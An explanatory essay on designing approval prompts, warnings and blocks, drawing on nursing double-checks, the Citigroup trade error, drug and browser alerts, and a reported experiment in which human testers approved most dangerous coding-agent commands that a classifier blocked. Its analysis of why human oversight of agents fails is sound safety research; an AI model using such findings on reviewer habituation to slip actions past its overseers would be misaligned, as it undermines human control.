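Nurses often have to check high-risk medicines in pairs. In a small randomised simulation by Amy Douglass and colleagues (2018), pairs caught more errors than nurses working alone. When the medicine came in the wrong vial, 54% of single nurses noticed, compared with 100% of pairs. When the dose was wrong for the patient's weight, 9% of single nurses and 33% of pairs caught it, although that difference could be due to chance. The vial's label gave pairs an obvious cue, but catching the wrong dose required a calculation that most of them didn't get right.

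Results from real wards are less encouraging. Alain Koyama and colleagues reviewed 13 studies in 2020 and found too little good evidence to conclude that double-checking reduces medication errors. Johanna Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched nurses give medicines to children in hospital. The nurses almost always did the required double-checks, but the checks were rarely independent. Usually one nurse told the other what the answer should be, or they worked through it together. Compared with a single nurse's check, these *primed* checks were not associated with fewer or less serious errors. The study was observational, and nurses may double-check the more difficult medicines, which could hide a benefit. But the lack of benefit is also what the Revlon payment would lead one to expect.

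In the customer table example, the check is primed if the developer messages a colleague, "I've checked this, it deletes the old test records, can you approve?" The colleague now has the same false belief. The software should instead send the colleague the original request and the preview, and hide the developer's verdict until the colleague has given their own. It also helps to choose a reviewer who knows different things from the developer. Someone in customer support might not be able to read SQL, but they would know that 8,000 is far more than the number of test accounts.

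Requiring a colleague's approval takes up their attention and delays the task until they are free, perhaps for hours. It makes sense for deleting thousands of live records or paying out hundreds of millions of dollars. If a company requires it for every command, colleagues will start approving just to be helpful.

### Two dialogs for the customer table

A weak dialog for the faulty command might look like this, with Enter set to press "Yes":

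```
Are you sure you want to run this command?

DELETE FROM customers WHERE created_at < '2025-01-01';

                               [ No ]   [ Yes ]
```

A correct clean-up would produce the same question and buttons. The only difference would be a condition that the developer has to remember to look for.

A better dialog describes the result and puts it on the button:

```
Delete 8,000 LIVE customers and 400 test records?

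Database:   customers-live
You asked:  "remove the old test records from the customer table"
To undo:    restore last night's backup

To continue, type the number of live customers
this will delete:  [          ]

[ Keep all records ]     [ Delete 8,000 live customers ]
```

Enter and Escape both keep the records. The delete button stays inactive for two seconds after the preview loads and until the developer has typed the number. With the corrected command, the same software would show something much shorter:

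```
Delete 400 test records?

Database:   customers-live
To undo:    restore last night's backup

[ Keep all records ]     [ Delete 400 test records ]
```

The correct version takes one click because it puts no live customers at risk. Developers have to type a confirmation only when the preview finds live customers, so they do it rarely, and being asked to type tells them that something is unusual. A company that deletes live accounts every day would lose this advantage and might instead send large deletions to a second person for review.

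The better dialog depends on the software being configured to use `is_test` to separate the two groups. Otherwise, the heading would read "Delete 8,400 customers?", which is weaker but still differs from the correct "Delete 400 customers?". Requiring a typed number also may not stop a developer who believes the old records are all rubbish. They can copy "8000" into the box and continue, much as the clinicians could copy a patient's initials from the header.

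## Adding warnings and blocks

The longer dialog for the customer table already works as a warning, because it appears only when the preview finds live customers. A designer has to decide what triggers such a warning and whether the reviewer may override it. Software that detects a risk can show a note and let the change proceed. It can also impose a *soft block*, which stops the change until the reviewer overrides it, or a *hard block*, which the reviewer can't override. The right choice depends largely on how often the software is wrong.

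### How many warnings are true

Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 commands are harmful, and that an automatic check flags 90% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones. Like a careful reviewer with the same rates, it flags about 50 harmless commands to catch 9 harmful ones, so only 15% of its warnings are true. In general,

share of warnings that are true = *h* × *s* / [*h* × *s* + (1 − *h*) × *f*],

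where *h* is again the share of changes that are harmful, and *s* and *f* are the shares of harmful and harmless changes that the check flags. Carli (2018), in *Quality of Decision Support in Computerized Provider Order Entry*, applies the same formula to drug alerts. With *s* fixed at 90%, the results are:

| Harmless changes flagged | True warnings if 1% of changes are harmful | True warnings if 0.1% are harmful |
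|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 2% |
| 1% | 48% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 47% |

Making the check more sensitive barely helps. If it flagged all 10 harmful commands instead of 9, the share of true warnings would rise only from 15% to 17%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% instead would raise that share to 48%. The table also shows that a check's warnings become less reliable as agents improve, because harmful proposals become rarer while the false alarms continue.

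At $5 per interruption, the 50 false alarms cost about $250. They also give the reviewer a reason to check the next warning less carefully. If a missed problem would waste an hour's work, checking a warning is worth up to nine minutes when 15% of warnings are true, but only about one minute when 2% are.

A false alarm costs more when the reviewer can't override it. If *p* is the share of warnings that are true, *r* the cost of stopping a harmless change and *L* the loss from a harmful one, a hard block is better than a soft block when

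(1 − *p*) × *r* < *p* × (1 − *c*) × *L*.

Here *c* is the catch rate after a warning, and the formula ignores the interruption itself. If 15% of warnings are true and reviewers refuse half of the harmful changes, a hard block makes sense only if a harmful change does more than 11 times as much damage as blocking a harmless one. Deleting 8,000 live customer records easily passes that test, because a wrong block only forces the developer to use a slower procedure. If 90% of warnings are true, a hard block makes sense even when a harmful change does only about a quarter as much damage as a wrong block.

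### The Citigroup trade of 2 May 2022

A trading error at Citigroup's London-based securities business triggered both hard and soft blocks. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), investigated it. Most of the details below come from the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024).

A trader wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares to offset part of a client's order. One of the tools for building the basket was unavailable, so the trader entered the basket directly into the order system. The system had separate fields for the value in dollars and the number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks.

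The trader then checked the size in a field that multiplied the number of units by the index price. Because the price feed was down, the software had substituted a price of −1, so the field showed −58,000,000. Apart from the minus sign, that was the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

At 08:56, a dialog appeared with 711 warning messages, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 of the messages concerned hard blocks and the rest soft blocks. The most important warning, about the basket's total value, was at the bottom of the list, on the last of 40 screens. It read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found", because the software lacked the price data to calculate the total.

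The dialog offered two buttons, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all". The trader chose to override without scrolling through the list. A second dialog, "Final Trade Confirmation", showed a value of about $196 billion for the remaining orders, and the trader clicked "OK".

#### What the blocks stopped and the dialogs didn't

| Stage | Value stopped | Value remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks on individual orders | $248 billion (58 orders) | $196 billion |
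| Dialog with 711 messages | None | $196 billion |
| Final confirmation | None | $196 billion |
| Orders the trading system couldn't accept | $7 billion (7 orders) | $189 billion |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | $163 billion (242 orders) | $26 billion |
| Cancellation by the trader | $24.6 billion (42 orders) | $1.4 billion, already sold |

Automatic controls stopped 94% of the basket's value, though $7 billion of that failed only because data was missing and markets were closed for the holiday. None was stopped by the dialogs. The failure of the final confirmation is more worrying because that dialog passes the test of whether a message would change if the action were wrong. It showed a total more than 3,000 times the intended one, and the trader still clicked "OK". The trader had just dismissed 711 messages, which may have made one more seem like a formality, but neither regulator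 established why the trader accepted it.

The trading system spread its sales over the day, so it sold only $1.4 billion in 14 minutes. The trader noticed an unexpected figure in a separate risk system at 09:07 and, after several attempts, cancelled the orders at 09:10. By then a broad index of European shares had briefly fallen by just over 4%, and the firm lost $48 million. One team monitoring trades received 284 alerts about large orders and didn't escalate them. Another team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts, and the team didn't send its email until 20 minutes after the cancellation.

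#### The regulators' reasoning

Both regulators considered the main failure to be the London desk's lack of a hard block on the total value of a basket. The firm's New York desk had had one since 2013. By the time of the error it was set at $4 billion, which would have stopped the entire trade. The London desk had a hard limit of $2 billion on each order within a basket. That was far too high for an error spread over 349 stocks, because the average order was worth about $1.3 billion, compared with about $166,000 in the basket the trader intended. Within two weeks, the firm cut the limit on each order to $250 million and added the $4 billion limit on the basket.

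A soft block is still useful under the new limits. If a trader typed one zero too many, a $58 million basket would become a $580 million one, which is well under the $4 billion limit. A hard limit low enough to stop that error would also stop legitimate large trades.

The FCA called the dialog "poorly designed". It objected to combining every type of limit in one list, showing only 18 lines, and letting traders override all the soft blocks without reading them. It thought a good dialog should prompt a trader to pause and review the order. The PRA also found that traders could easily click through the warnings. *The Citi fat finger fines ... and UI design*, a commentary by the law firm Linklaters, suggests that the design may even have trained traders to do so.

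The list needed to be shorter, because traders forced to scroll through 40 screens of similar lines would mostly learn to scroll quickly. The regulators fined the firm £61.6 million in total, both for this trade and for wider weaknesses in its controls.

### Drug-safety alerts

Hospital ordering systems warn clinicians about drugs that interact dangerously, and clinicians override most of these warnings. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) estimates an override rate of 79.8% (95% interval 73.0% to 86.7%) from 44 studies. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) estimates 90% from 16 studies.

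Overriding an alert can be the right decision. In the studies Carli reviewed, usually only 20% to 40% of drug alerts were relevant to the patient. If 30 of 100 alerts are relevant, a clinician with perfect judgement should override the other 70. A clinician who overrides 80 must be overriding at least 10 relevant alerts, but may have a good reason, such as a plan to monitor the patient. In O'Sullivan and colleagues' review, the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, so an average override rate is a poor measure of whether clinicians are choosing well.

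The effect on patients is also uncertain. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, combined eight studies with 43,413 patients. Alerts modestly changed what clinicians prescribed, but the fall in harmful interactions was small and could be due to chance (odds ratio 0.86, 95% interval 0.56 to 1.34). AHRQ's *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, however, reports moderately strong evidence that ordering systems with medication alerts reduce errors. It covers many kinds of medication alert, and not every prevented error would have harmed the patient.

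#### Reminders, warnings and blocks

*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three levels of response at a hospital in Shanghai. The prescription review software flagged 123,914 prescriptions in 2024.

| What the software required | Flagged prescriptions stopped |
|---|---|
| Nothing (a reminder only) | 517 of 52,146 (1.0%) |
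| Revise the prescription or give a reason | 37,039 of 68,341 (54.2%) |
| Revise the prescription | 3,321 of 3,427 (96.9%) |

The hospital applied different rules at each level, so the reminders may have been based on weaker objections. But a reminder that stops only 1% of the prescriptions it flags is hardly worth showing.

When a pharmacist was online, the software sent them each prescription that had a written reason and issued it unless the pharmacist objected within 30 seconds. The pharmacist ran out of time in about a fifth of the 1,384 cases. Physicians could reject a pharmacist's objection by writing another reason. They did so in 60 of 220 cases, and the software issued 58 of those prescriptions.

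A check can have a low override rate and still miss most errors, because the rate only counts warnings that appeared. Until April 2024, one hospital's software flagged two to four wrong doses a month of a nasal spray. After pharmacists corrected the rule for children, it flagged 3,022 in May.

#### A hard block that delayed treatment

Brian Strom and colleagues tested a much stronger alert in a randomised trial published in 2010. It covered orders that combined warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with an antibiotic that can cause dangerous bleeding in patients taking warfarin. Penn Medicine, the university health system where the trial took place, calls the alert a "nearly hard stop". The alert blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. In the comparison group, the hospitals' pharmacists intervened as usual.

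Nearly 2,000 clinicians took part, and their orders triggered 342 alerts. Clinicians gave up the order after 57.2% of alerts in the group with the block, compared with 13.5% in the other group. The ethics board stopped the trial after about six months because four patients in the group with the block had waited too long for a drug they needed. Two of the delays involved warfarin and two involved the antibiotic, but none of the four patients came to harm.

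The trial counted an alert as successful if the clinician didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes. This measure also counted cases where the clinician gave up on a drug the patient needed, so the result combines the catch rate with the wrong refusal rate. The board saw the difference only because someone was monitoring the patients. It had originally rejected the study because it believed the block would so obviously work that withholding it from the comparison group would be unethical.

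When a block has legitimate exceptions, users therefore need a fast way to reach someone who can approve them. The two hospitals later had a pharmacist call the prescriber instead. About 300 of their patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reason.

#### Narrowly targeted alerts

*System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* (Smith, Lanham and colleagues, 2024) describes alerts at the University of Michigan's health system for two anticoagulants, apixaban and rivaroxaban, in patients with one heart condition. An alert appeared only if the order conflicted with the drug's label, for instance because the dose was wrong for the patient's kidney function. The researchers left out alerts about liver function because doctors had no agreed measure for setting the dose.

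Of 243 alerts, 83 (34.2%) were followed by a changed prescription. This is well above the 10% to 20% that the pooled override rates imply for interaction alerts, but the drugs and hospitals differ. Every clinician in the pilot received alerts, so the pilot can't show how many of the prescriptions would have changed without them.

People don't always follow accurate warnings. Only 16 alerts (6.6%) were false because of incomplete data, typically because the clinician had typed an instruction such as "take a half-tablet twice daily" as free text, which the software couldn't interpret. Yet clinicians overrode two thirds of the alerts. Some may have disagreed with the label, and others may have had a clinical reason to depart from it, which the 6.6% doesn't include.

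Clinicians may also know something the rule leaves out. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts for patients whose genes make them slow to clear certain painkillers. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts (63%). They accepted 40% of alerts when the patient had taken such a painkiller before and 96% when the patient had not. They may have reasoned that a patient who had tolerated the drug could take it again. A better alert would address that reasoning directly, whether or not it is sound.

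### Browser warnings

The largest body of field data on warnings comes from web browsers. A certificate warning appears when the browser can't confirm that it has a private connection to the right website. In 2009, Joshua Sunshine and colleagues tested such warnings on 100 people in a laboratory. Their new designs worked better than the existing ones, but many people still ignored them. The researchers concluded that browsers should rely less on warnings, and should instead block unsafe connections and show no warning in harmless situations.

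Later data from real users was more encouraging for some warnings. *Alice in Warningland*, by Akhawe and Felt, analysed over 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome.

| Warning | Users who continued anyway |
|---|---|
| Malware or phishing, Firefox | About 10% |
| Malware or phishing, Chrome | About 25% |
| Certificate, Firefox | About 33% |
| Certificate, Chrome | 70.2% |

People therefore don't ignore all warnings, and they ignored Chrome's certificate warnings far more than its malware warnings. False alarms could explain the difference, since certificate warnings often result from badly configured websites. According to WeLiveSecurity's *Warning fatigue means browser users ignore up to 70% of security alerts* (2013), the researchers couldn't say whether Chrome's users were ignoring valid warnings or the browser was showing too many invalid ones.

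#### More obedience, little more understanding

Google redesigned Chrome's certificate warning and reported the results in 2015. It removed technical terms from the main text, made the "Back to safety" button stand out, and hid the link to proceed behind an "Advanced" button. SecurityWeek reports that the share of people who heeded the warning rose from 31% to 58% in a field experiment, and from 37% to 62% after the release.

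The layout accounted for nearly all of this change. Felt's slides on the experiment give the share as 30.9% with the old warning, 32.1% with new wording alone, and 58.3% with both the new wording and the new layout. Each group included more than 4,000 warnings. Sophos' *Google redesigns security warnings after 70% of Chrome users ignore them* reports that comprehension remained low for every wording Google tested, which disappointed the company's researchers.

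Heeding a warning is useful only if the warning is true. Suppose that 1% of certificate warnings indicate a real attack and that people respond to true and false warnings alike. For every 10,000 warnings, raising the share of people who turn back from 37% to 62% protects 25 more people from an attack, but also turns 2,475 more away from harmless websites. That can still be worthwhile on the web, where an attacker may steal someone's bank password and turning back is usually a minor inconvenience. Hiding the approve button in an approval step would similarly raise both the share of bad changes caught and the share of good changes wrongly refused. Reviewers can catch more bad changes without refusing more good ones only if they understand the warning.

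#### What browsers do in 2026

Browsers have adopted part of Sunshine and colleagues' advice. A website can instruct browsers to accept only secure connections to it. If its certificate then fails, Chrome and Firefox block the visitor and show no link to proceed. The website's owner decides this in advance and can judge better than a visitor whether an exception could be legitimate.

Browsers also try to remove false alarms. If a certificate seems invalid because the computer's clock is wrong, Chrome tells the user to fix the clock instead of warning of a possible attack. "Warn only when under attack" was the first item on the to-do list in Felt's slides.

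In October 2025, Google announced that Chrome 154, planned for October 2026, would by default show a warning and ask for permission before opening a public website without encryption. To limit the number of prompts, Chrome would not ask repeatedly about sites the person visits regularly.

### Deciding what to show

The most serious item should come first, with similar items grouped. Most of Citigroup's soft-block messages warned that an order was too large, either in dollars or compared with normal trading in that stock. Two lines, each with a count, could have replaced hundreds. The basket's total value should have appeared above them because it was the only figure that made the error obvious.

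Hard blocks should appear separately from soft warnings. In Citigroup's dialog, one click dismissed the soft warnings and dropped the 58 blocked orders, while the other 291 went ahead. The blocked orders were strong evidence that something was wrong with the entire basket, but a reviewer could easily think the software had already dealt with the dangerous part. If part of a change triggers a hard block, the software should hold the whole change until somebody finds out why. For example, if an agent submits ten database commands together and a hard block stops one of them, the other nine should wait.

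Under these rules, the trader would have seen something like this, with no button to override it:

```
BLOCKED: this basket is worth $444 billion.
The limit for this desk is $4 billion.

You entered 58,000,000 in "Quantity" (index units).
To enter an amount in dollars, use "Notional".

[ Go back and correct ]
```

The message includes the evidence, so the trader can find the error without working out what triggered the block. The better dialog for the `DELETE` command does this too, by showing the count of live customers. The evidence also has to match what the reviewer sees elsewhere. In Smith and colleagues' pilot, a clinician reported an alert as wrong because its figure for kidney function differed from the one in the patient's record. Both figures were correct but used different measures, so the researchers added a sentence to explain this. Another alert recommended stopping a drug but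 had no button for doing so, which they also fixed.

If a check lacks the data it needs, the dialog should show this at the top and hold the change if the stakes are high. At Citigroup, missing prices disabled the warning about the basket's value and produced the reassuring figure of −58,000,000. If the preview for the customer table can't count the live customers, the dialog should show that the count is unavailable instead of showing a zero or leaving the line out.

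Finally, designers should remove warnings that are nearly always wrong, or narrow the conditions that trigger them. Many are faulty. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that appeared when physicians opened a patient's medication list before the pharmacists had finished their part of it. Carli cites an alert for low platelet counts that was right 36% of the time when any low count triggered it, and 83% when the count had to have fallen by at least half since the last test. The narrower version will miss some patients whose count falls more slowly, so a hospital would also need to measure how many it misses.

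Override rates alone don't show which warnings to remove, because people also override true ones. Somebody has to check a sample of overridden warnings to see whether they were true. If none of 300 was, the share of true ones is probably below 1%. That is low enough to delete a warning about a misnamed file, but even 1% could justify keeping a warning about erasing live customer data while the company looks for a more precise condition to trigger it.

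## Keeping attention when prompts repeat

Even after a designer removes the useless warnings, the remaining warnings and ordinary permission prompts will repeat. By the sixtieth prompt of the afternoon, the developer may approve the faulty `DELETE` even though the screen shows that it covers 8,000 live customers.

One reason is habituation. The prompt looks like the previous fifty-nine, so the developer sees it without taking it in.

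The developer may also have reasonably decided that checking isn't worth the time. Suppose they start the day believing that one prompt in 20 is harmful, and give that belief as much weight as experience with 20 prompts. After 50 harmless prompts, their estimate falls to one in 70. If an error would set them back an hour, a check is worth three minutes at the start of the day but only 51 seconds after those 50 prompts. Missed errors make the estimate too low, because the developer counts a harmful change they approved unread as harmless until the damage appears.

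A reviewer who does check can still reach the wrong answer, because people often miss rare things. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered images for tools. They missed about 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did.

| Reason | What it predicts | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Attention falls with repetition and recovers after a rest or a change of appearance | Prompts that look different, and breaks |
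| Inference from harmless prompts | People check less as harmless prompts accumulate, and more when an error would cost them more | Fewer harmless prompts, and quicker checks |
| Rare targets | People who look at every prompt still miss more harmful changes, and wrongly refuse fewer harmless ones | A larger share of harmful changes among those reviewed, and feedback on errors |

A long run of harmless prompts produces all three effects at once, so a falling catch rate doesn't by itself show which remedy to use.

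### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

The most direct evidence on coding agents comes from an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, in which 1,053 paid testers and auto mode's classifier judged the same dangerous commands. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. The dangerous command appeared partway through each session and never ran.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
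|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| **Total** | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

If the tester had then reviewed every command that auto mode allowed, the combined catch rate would have been 89.6%, barely higher than auto mode's alone. Testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they were more likely to miss the commands that auto mode also missed.

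Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. All three explanations predict this decline. But repetition within the session can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even near the start. They may already have had years of practice at dismissing dialogs, may not have understood the command, or may not have cared what happened to a test environment.

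The decline is less certain than the overall rate. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers saw 50 prompts, or whether the vendor chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who approved quickly from the start.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the result has two possible explanations. Perhaps 14% of the testers were careful people who would catch most dangerous commands, and a company would benefit from choosing its reviewers well. Or perhaps every tester would catch a dangerous command about 14% of the time, and choosing between them wouldn't help. Showing each tester several dangerous commands would have distinguished the two, although testers might then have guessed the purpose of the study.

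The most important missing figure is how often the testers refused harmless prompts. Claude Code's users refuse 3% of all permission prompts. If the testers refused harmless prompts at about that rate, refusing 5% of the dangerous ones late in a session was hardly better than refusing at random. If they refused almost no harmless prompts, they were still recognising some danger. The announcement also omits how often auto mode blocked harmless commands in these sessions, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic was comparing its own product with the practice it wanted to replace. It doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was.

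*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that developers often approve actions without much scrutiny. In a survey, 203 developers reported how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review, and 64% said they frequently did so for at least one type. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Among developers who reviewed code carefully, 61% frequently approved at least one type without close review, compared with 67% of the others, which was not a reliable difference.

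### Habituation and changing warnings

In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues used brain scans to show how quickly people habituate to warnings. Activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling after that. People habituated less to *polymorphic* warnings, which change their appearance, both in the scans and in a separate experiment that tracked mouse movements.

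Reduced brain activity doesn't necessarily mean worse decisions, since a familiar image also takes less effort to recognise. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, therefore combined a laboratory study with a field experiment. In the laboratory, brain scans and eye tracking over a five-day working week showed that attention to the warnings fell, though it partly recovered between days. In the field experiment, people saw permission warnings as they installed apps on their own phones for three weeks. Adherence to standard warnings fell substantially, while adherence to warnings that changed fell more slowly and remained high.

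BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018) reports a 20 percent benefit from changing the warnings, but doesn't make clear whether that means a relative increase or percentage points. Boing Boing's *Eye tracking and fMRI confirm that we don't even perceive security warnings* (2018) quotes the researchers as reporting that four variations were enough to sustain attention significantly better.

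These experiments are good evidence that habituation makes people ignore warnings even apart from any inference that the warnings are harmless. A new colour or layout doesn't make a warning more likely to be true, so someone relying only on that inference should have ignored the new version too, unless they took the new look as a sign of a new problem. The remaining decline could mean that people also got used to the variation. Three weeks is short compared with the years a developer may use one tool, so it isn't known how long the advantage lasts.

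Habituation can also carry over from one dialog to another. In 2010, Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell published a field experiment that showed a consent dialog, in several designs, to 80,000 users of an online anonymity tool. Busse, Fahl and colleagues report in *Replication* that people were more likely to agree when the dialog looked like a typical software licence. They had presumably learned to treat licence agreements as a formality, but the experiment compared designs and didn't follow people over time, so it didn't measure habituation directly. An approval dialog for deleting customers therefore shouldn't look like the box that announces a software update.

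#### Moving the buttons

Some designers might try to keep reviewers alert by moving the approve button around. This disrupts a *habit*, an automatic response to a familiar cue. Garaialde, Bowers and colleagues measured what happens when a layout stops being predictable in *Quantifying the Impact of Making and Breaking Interface Habits*. In a laboratory, 19 people chose the correct name for a picture from two labels. The labels changed sides at random for 80 trials, stayed in place for 80, and then changed at random again.

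| Position of the labels | Average response time | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.16 seconds | 6.2% |
| Fixed | 0.72 seconds | 2.4% |
| Random again | 1.18 seconds | 7.6% |

The researchers also sent notification dialogs to 18 people's smartphones over 22 days. People again became faster with practice and lost the gain when the layout changed.

Shuffling the buttons would therefore slow the developer by about half a second, which isn't enough time to read a command. It would also cause more slips, and a developer who had decided to refuse the `DELETE` might press "approve" because the buttons had swapped places. The buttons should stay where they are, and any variation should be in the content the reviewer needs to read.

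### Features that draw attention to the text

In *Your Attention Please* (2013), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues tested several ways of drawing people's attention to the important line in a dialog. In their first experiment, 2,277 online workers who thought they were reviewing games saw what looked like a Windows request to install Microsoft software. For about half of them, the publisher was listed as "Miicr0s0ft". A separate experiment, which 872 people finished, tested the effect of repetition. People answered "Yes" to the same dialog repeatedly, for 150 seconds in most groups. Then one line changed to a message that they could finish early by pressing "No".

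Some groups saw an ordinary dialog, and others saw one with the important line on a yellow background. Other designs disabled the "Yes" or "Install" button until an animated highlight had reached the line and a delay had passed, or until the person had swiped the mouse across the line or retyped it.

| Feature | Installed suspicious software | Installed genuine software | Noticed the changed line at once after heavy repetition |
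|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 of 87 (61%) | 64 of 101 (63%) | 14% |
| Yellow background | 37 of 94 (39%) | 71 of 110 (65%) | 15% |
| Animated highlight with a delay | 30 of 96 (31%) | 56 of 94 (60%) | 59% |
| Swiping across the line | 31 of 86 (36%) | 50 of 90 (56%) | 58% |
| Retyping the line | 31 of 96 (32%) | 50 of 84 (60%) | 73% |

The yellow background reduced suspicious installations by a third among people who saw it once and left genuine ones about the same, which is what an approval step needs. After heavy repetition, it was no better than an ordinary dialog. A test that shows each person a single prompt can therefore make a design look far better than it will be after a month of use.

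#### How well the features last

A year later, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, in *Harder to Ignore?*, varied how many dialogs people saw before the line changed. Without any special feature, the share who responded to the change fell threefold between the least and the most repetition. With swiping and retyping, it didn't fall. Busse and colleagues published a repeat of part of this experiment in 2019.

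| Dialogs before the change | Original, no feature | Original, swipe | Repeat, no feature | Repeat, swipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 of 106 (47%) | 61 of 106 (58%) | 28 of 99 (28%) | 51 of 93 (55%) |
| 3 | 43 of 107 (40%) | 65 of 113 (58%) | 23 of 104 (22%) | 41 of 93 (44%) |
| 20 | 24 of 114 (21%) | 59 of 107 (55%) | 14 of 94 (15%) | 32 of 87 (37%) |

(The threefold fall must include the original study's longest condition, 150 seconds of dialogs, because the fall from one dialog to 20 is only about twofold.)

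In the repeat experiment, swiping's effect fell from 55% to 37%, but it still worked more than twice as well as an ordinary dialog after 20 repetitions. Busse and colleagues didn't test retyping again, so the evidence for its apparent resistance to habituation comes from the original experiment.

#### Why handling the text works

People get used to a yellow background and stop noticing it, as they do with the rest of the dialog. During a delay, they can look elsewhere until the button works. To retype the line, they have to read it. In these experiments, the line gave a running count, in words, of the dialogs the person had dismissed, so it changed each time and nobody could retype it from memory.

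Swiping depends less on the text, because the same left-to-right movement works for any line. People can learn to make it without reading, which may be why the effect of swiping faded in the repeat. This explanation fits the results, but none of these experiments tested it directly.

If that is right, forced interaction keeps working only when the text varies. This is another reason to make the developer retype the number of live customers instead of the table's name, which they could soon type without looking at the screen. The patient dialog with the 2.5-second delay also showed clinicians different details for each patient, and its benefit was still visible two years later.

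Forcing people to handle the text slows them down and can reduce approvals of harmless requests as well as dangerous ones. The first swipe took a median of 37 seconds because people had to work out what to do. With practice this fell to under five seconds, about three or four more than an ordinary dialog. In a smaller experiment, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues asked people to let a game access their computer. Retyping reduced approvals of a dangerous request from 51% to 7%, but it also reduced approvals of a harmless one from 57% to 23%. Increasing a delay from five seconds to ten likewise lowered dangerous approvals from 27% to 19% and harmless ones from 36% to 24%. The groups were small, but the pattern suggests that some people were giving up on the game instead of judging the request.

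These features also mainly help reviewers notice the text, which is the first stage of review. In the repetition experiments, the changed line contained an instruction on exactly what to press, and people got a reward for following it. A reviewer who notices "8,000 live customers" still has to realise that the number should be zero.

### When harmful changes are rare

Epping, Caplin and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy (*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, 2026). When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous ones. They knew the percentage in advance and answered for every image, so the misses were wrong judgements rather than skipped images.

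Taking a majority vote among seven students made the miss rate even higher. If each person catches 49% of the cancerous cells and their errors are independent, the chance that at least two out of three catch one is

0.49³ + 3 × 0.49² × 0.51 ≈ 0.485,

which is slightly worse than one person's chance. If several people review a change, a single refusal should therefore be enough to stop it until somebody has looked into the objection.

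Answering "healthy" more often makes sense when all errors cost the same, because always giving that answer is right 90% of the time. At an approval step, a missed harmful change usually costs far more than a wrong refusal. If a wrong refusal costs $20 and a harmful change costs $2,000, refusing is cheaper on average whenever the chance of harm exceeds 20/(20 + 2,000), or about 1%. A reviewer who refuses only changes they think are probably harmful will therefore approve too many harmful ones.

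Epping and colleagues then tried to shift people's threshold for calling a cell cancerous, in a field experiment with 290 users of a platform for labelling medical images. Users got feedback on their answers for a third of the images. Of the remaining images, 20% showed cancerous cells. When 20% of the images with feedback also showed cancerous cells, people missed roughly 35–40% of the cancerous cells and wrongly flagged 10–15% of the healthy ones. When half of the images with feedback showed cancerous cells, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images too, but raised more false alarms.

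Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also helped when people's answers were combined. With feedback at 20%, combining nine people's yes-or-no answers missed 28% of the cancerous cells, while combining nine people's probabilities missed about 9%, with a false alarm rate of about 3%. The probabilities were first corrected statistically using images with known answers. Few approval steps have nine reviewers, and correcting each person's answers separately made individual misses more common. But a company could let reviewers mark a change as "unsure" and send it for a closer look.

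A company can give reviewers more practice with harmful changes by mixing in *seeded tests*, which are harmless changes that look harmful. This takes many tests if real harm is rare. If 10 of 1,000 changes are harmful, it would take 100 tests to raise the share that look harmful to 10%, and 980 to raise it to half. Removing harmless prompts also raises the share, without adding to anyone's work.

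### Fewer prompts

Removing prompts for harmless changes addresses all three causes. People see fewer repetitions, the next prompt is more likely to matter, and harmful changes make up a larger share of the changes they review. But a filter may also remove prompts for some harmful changes.

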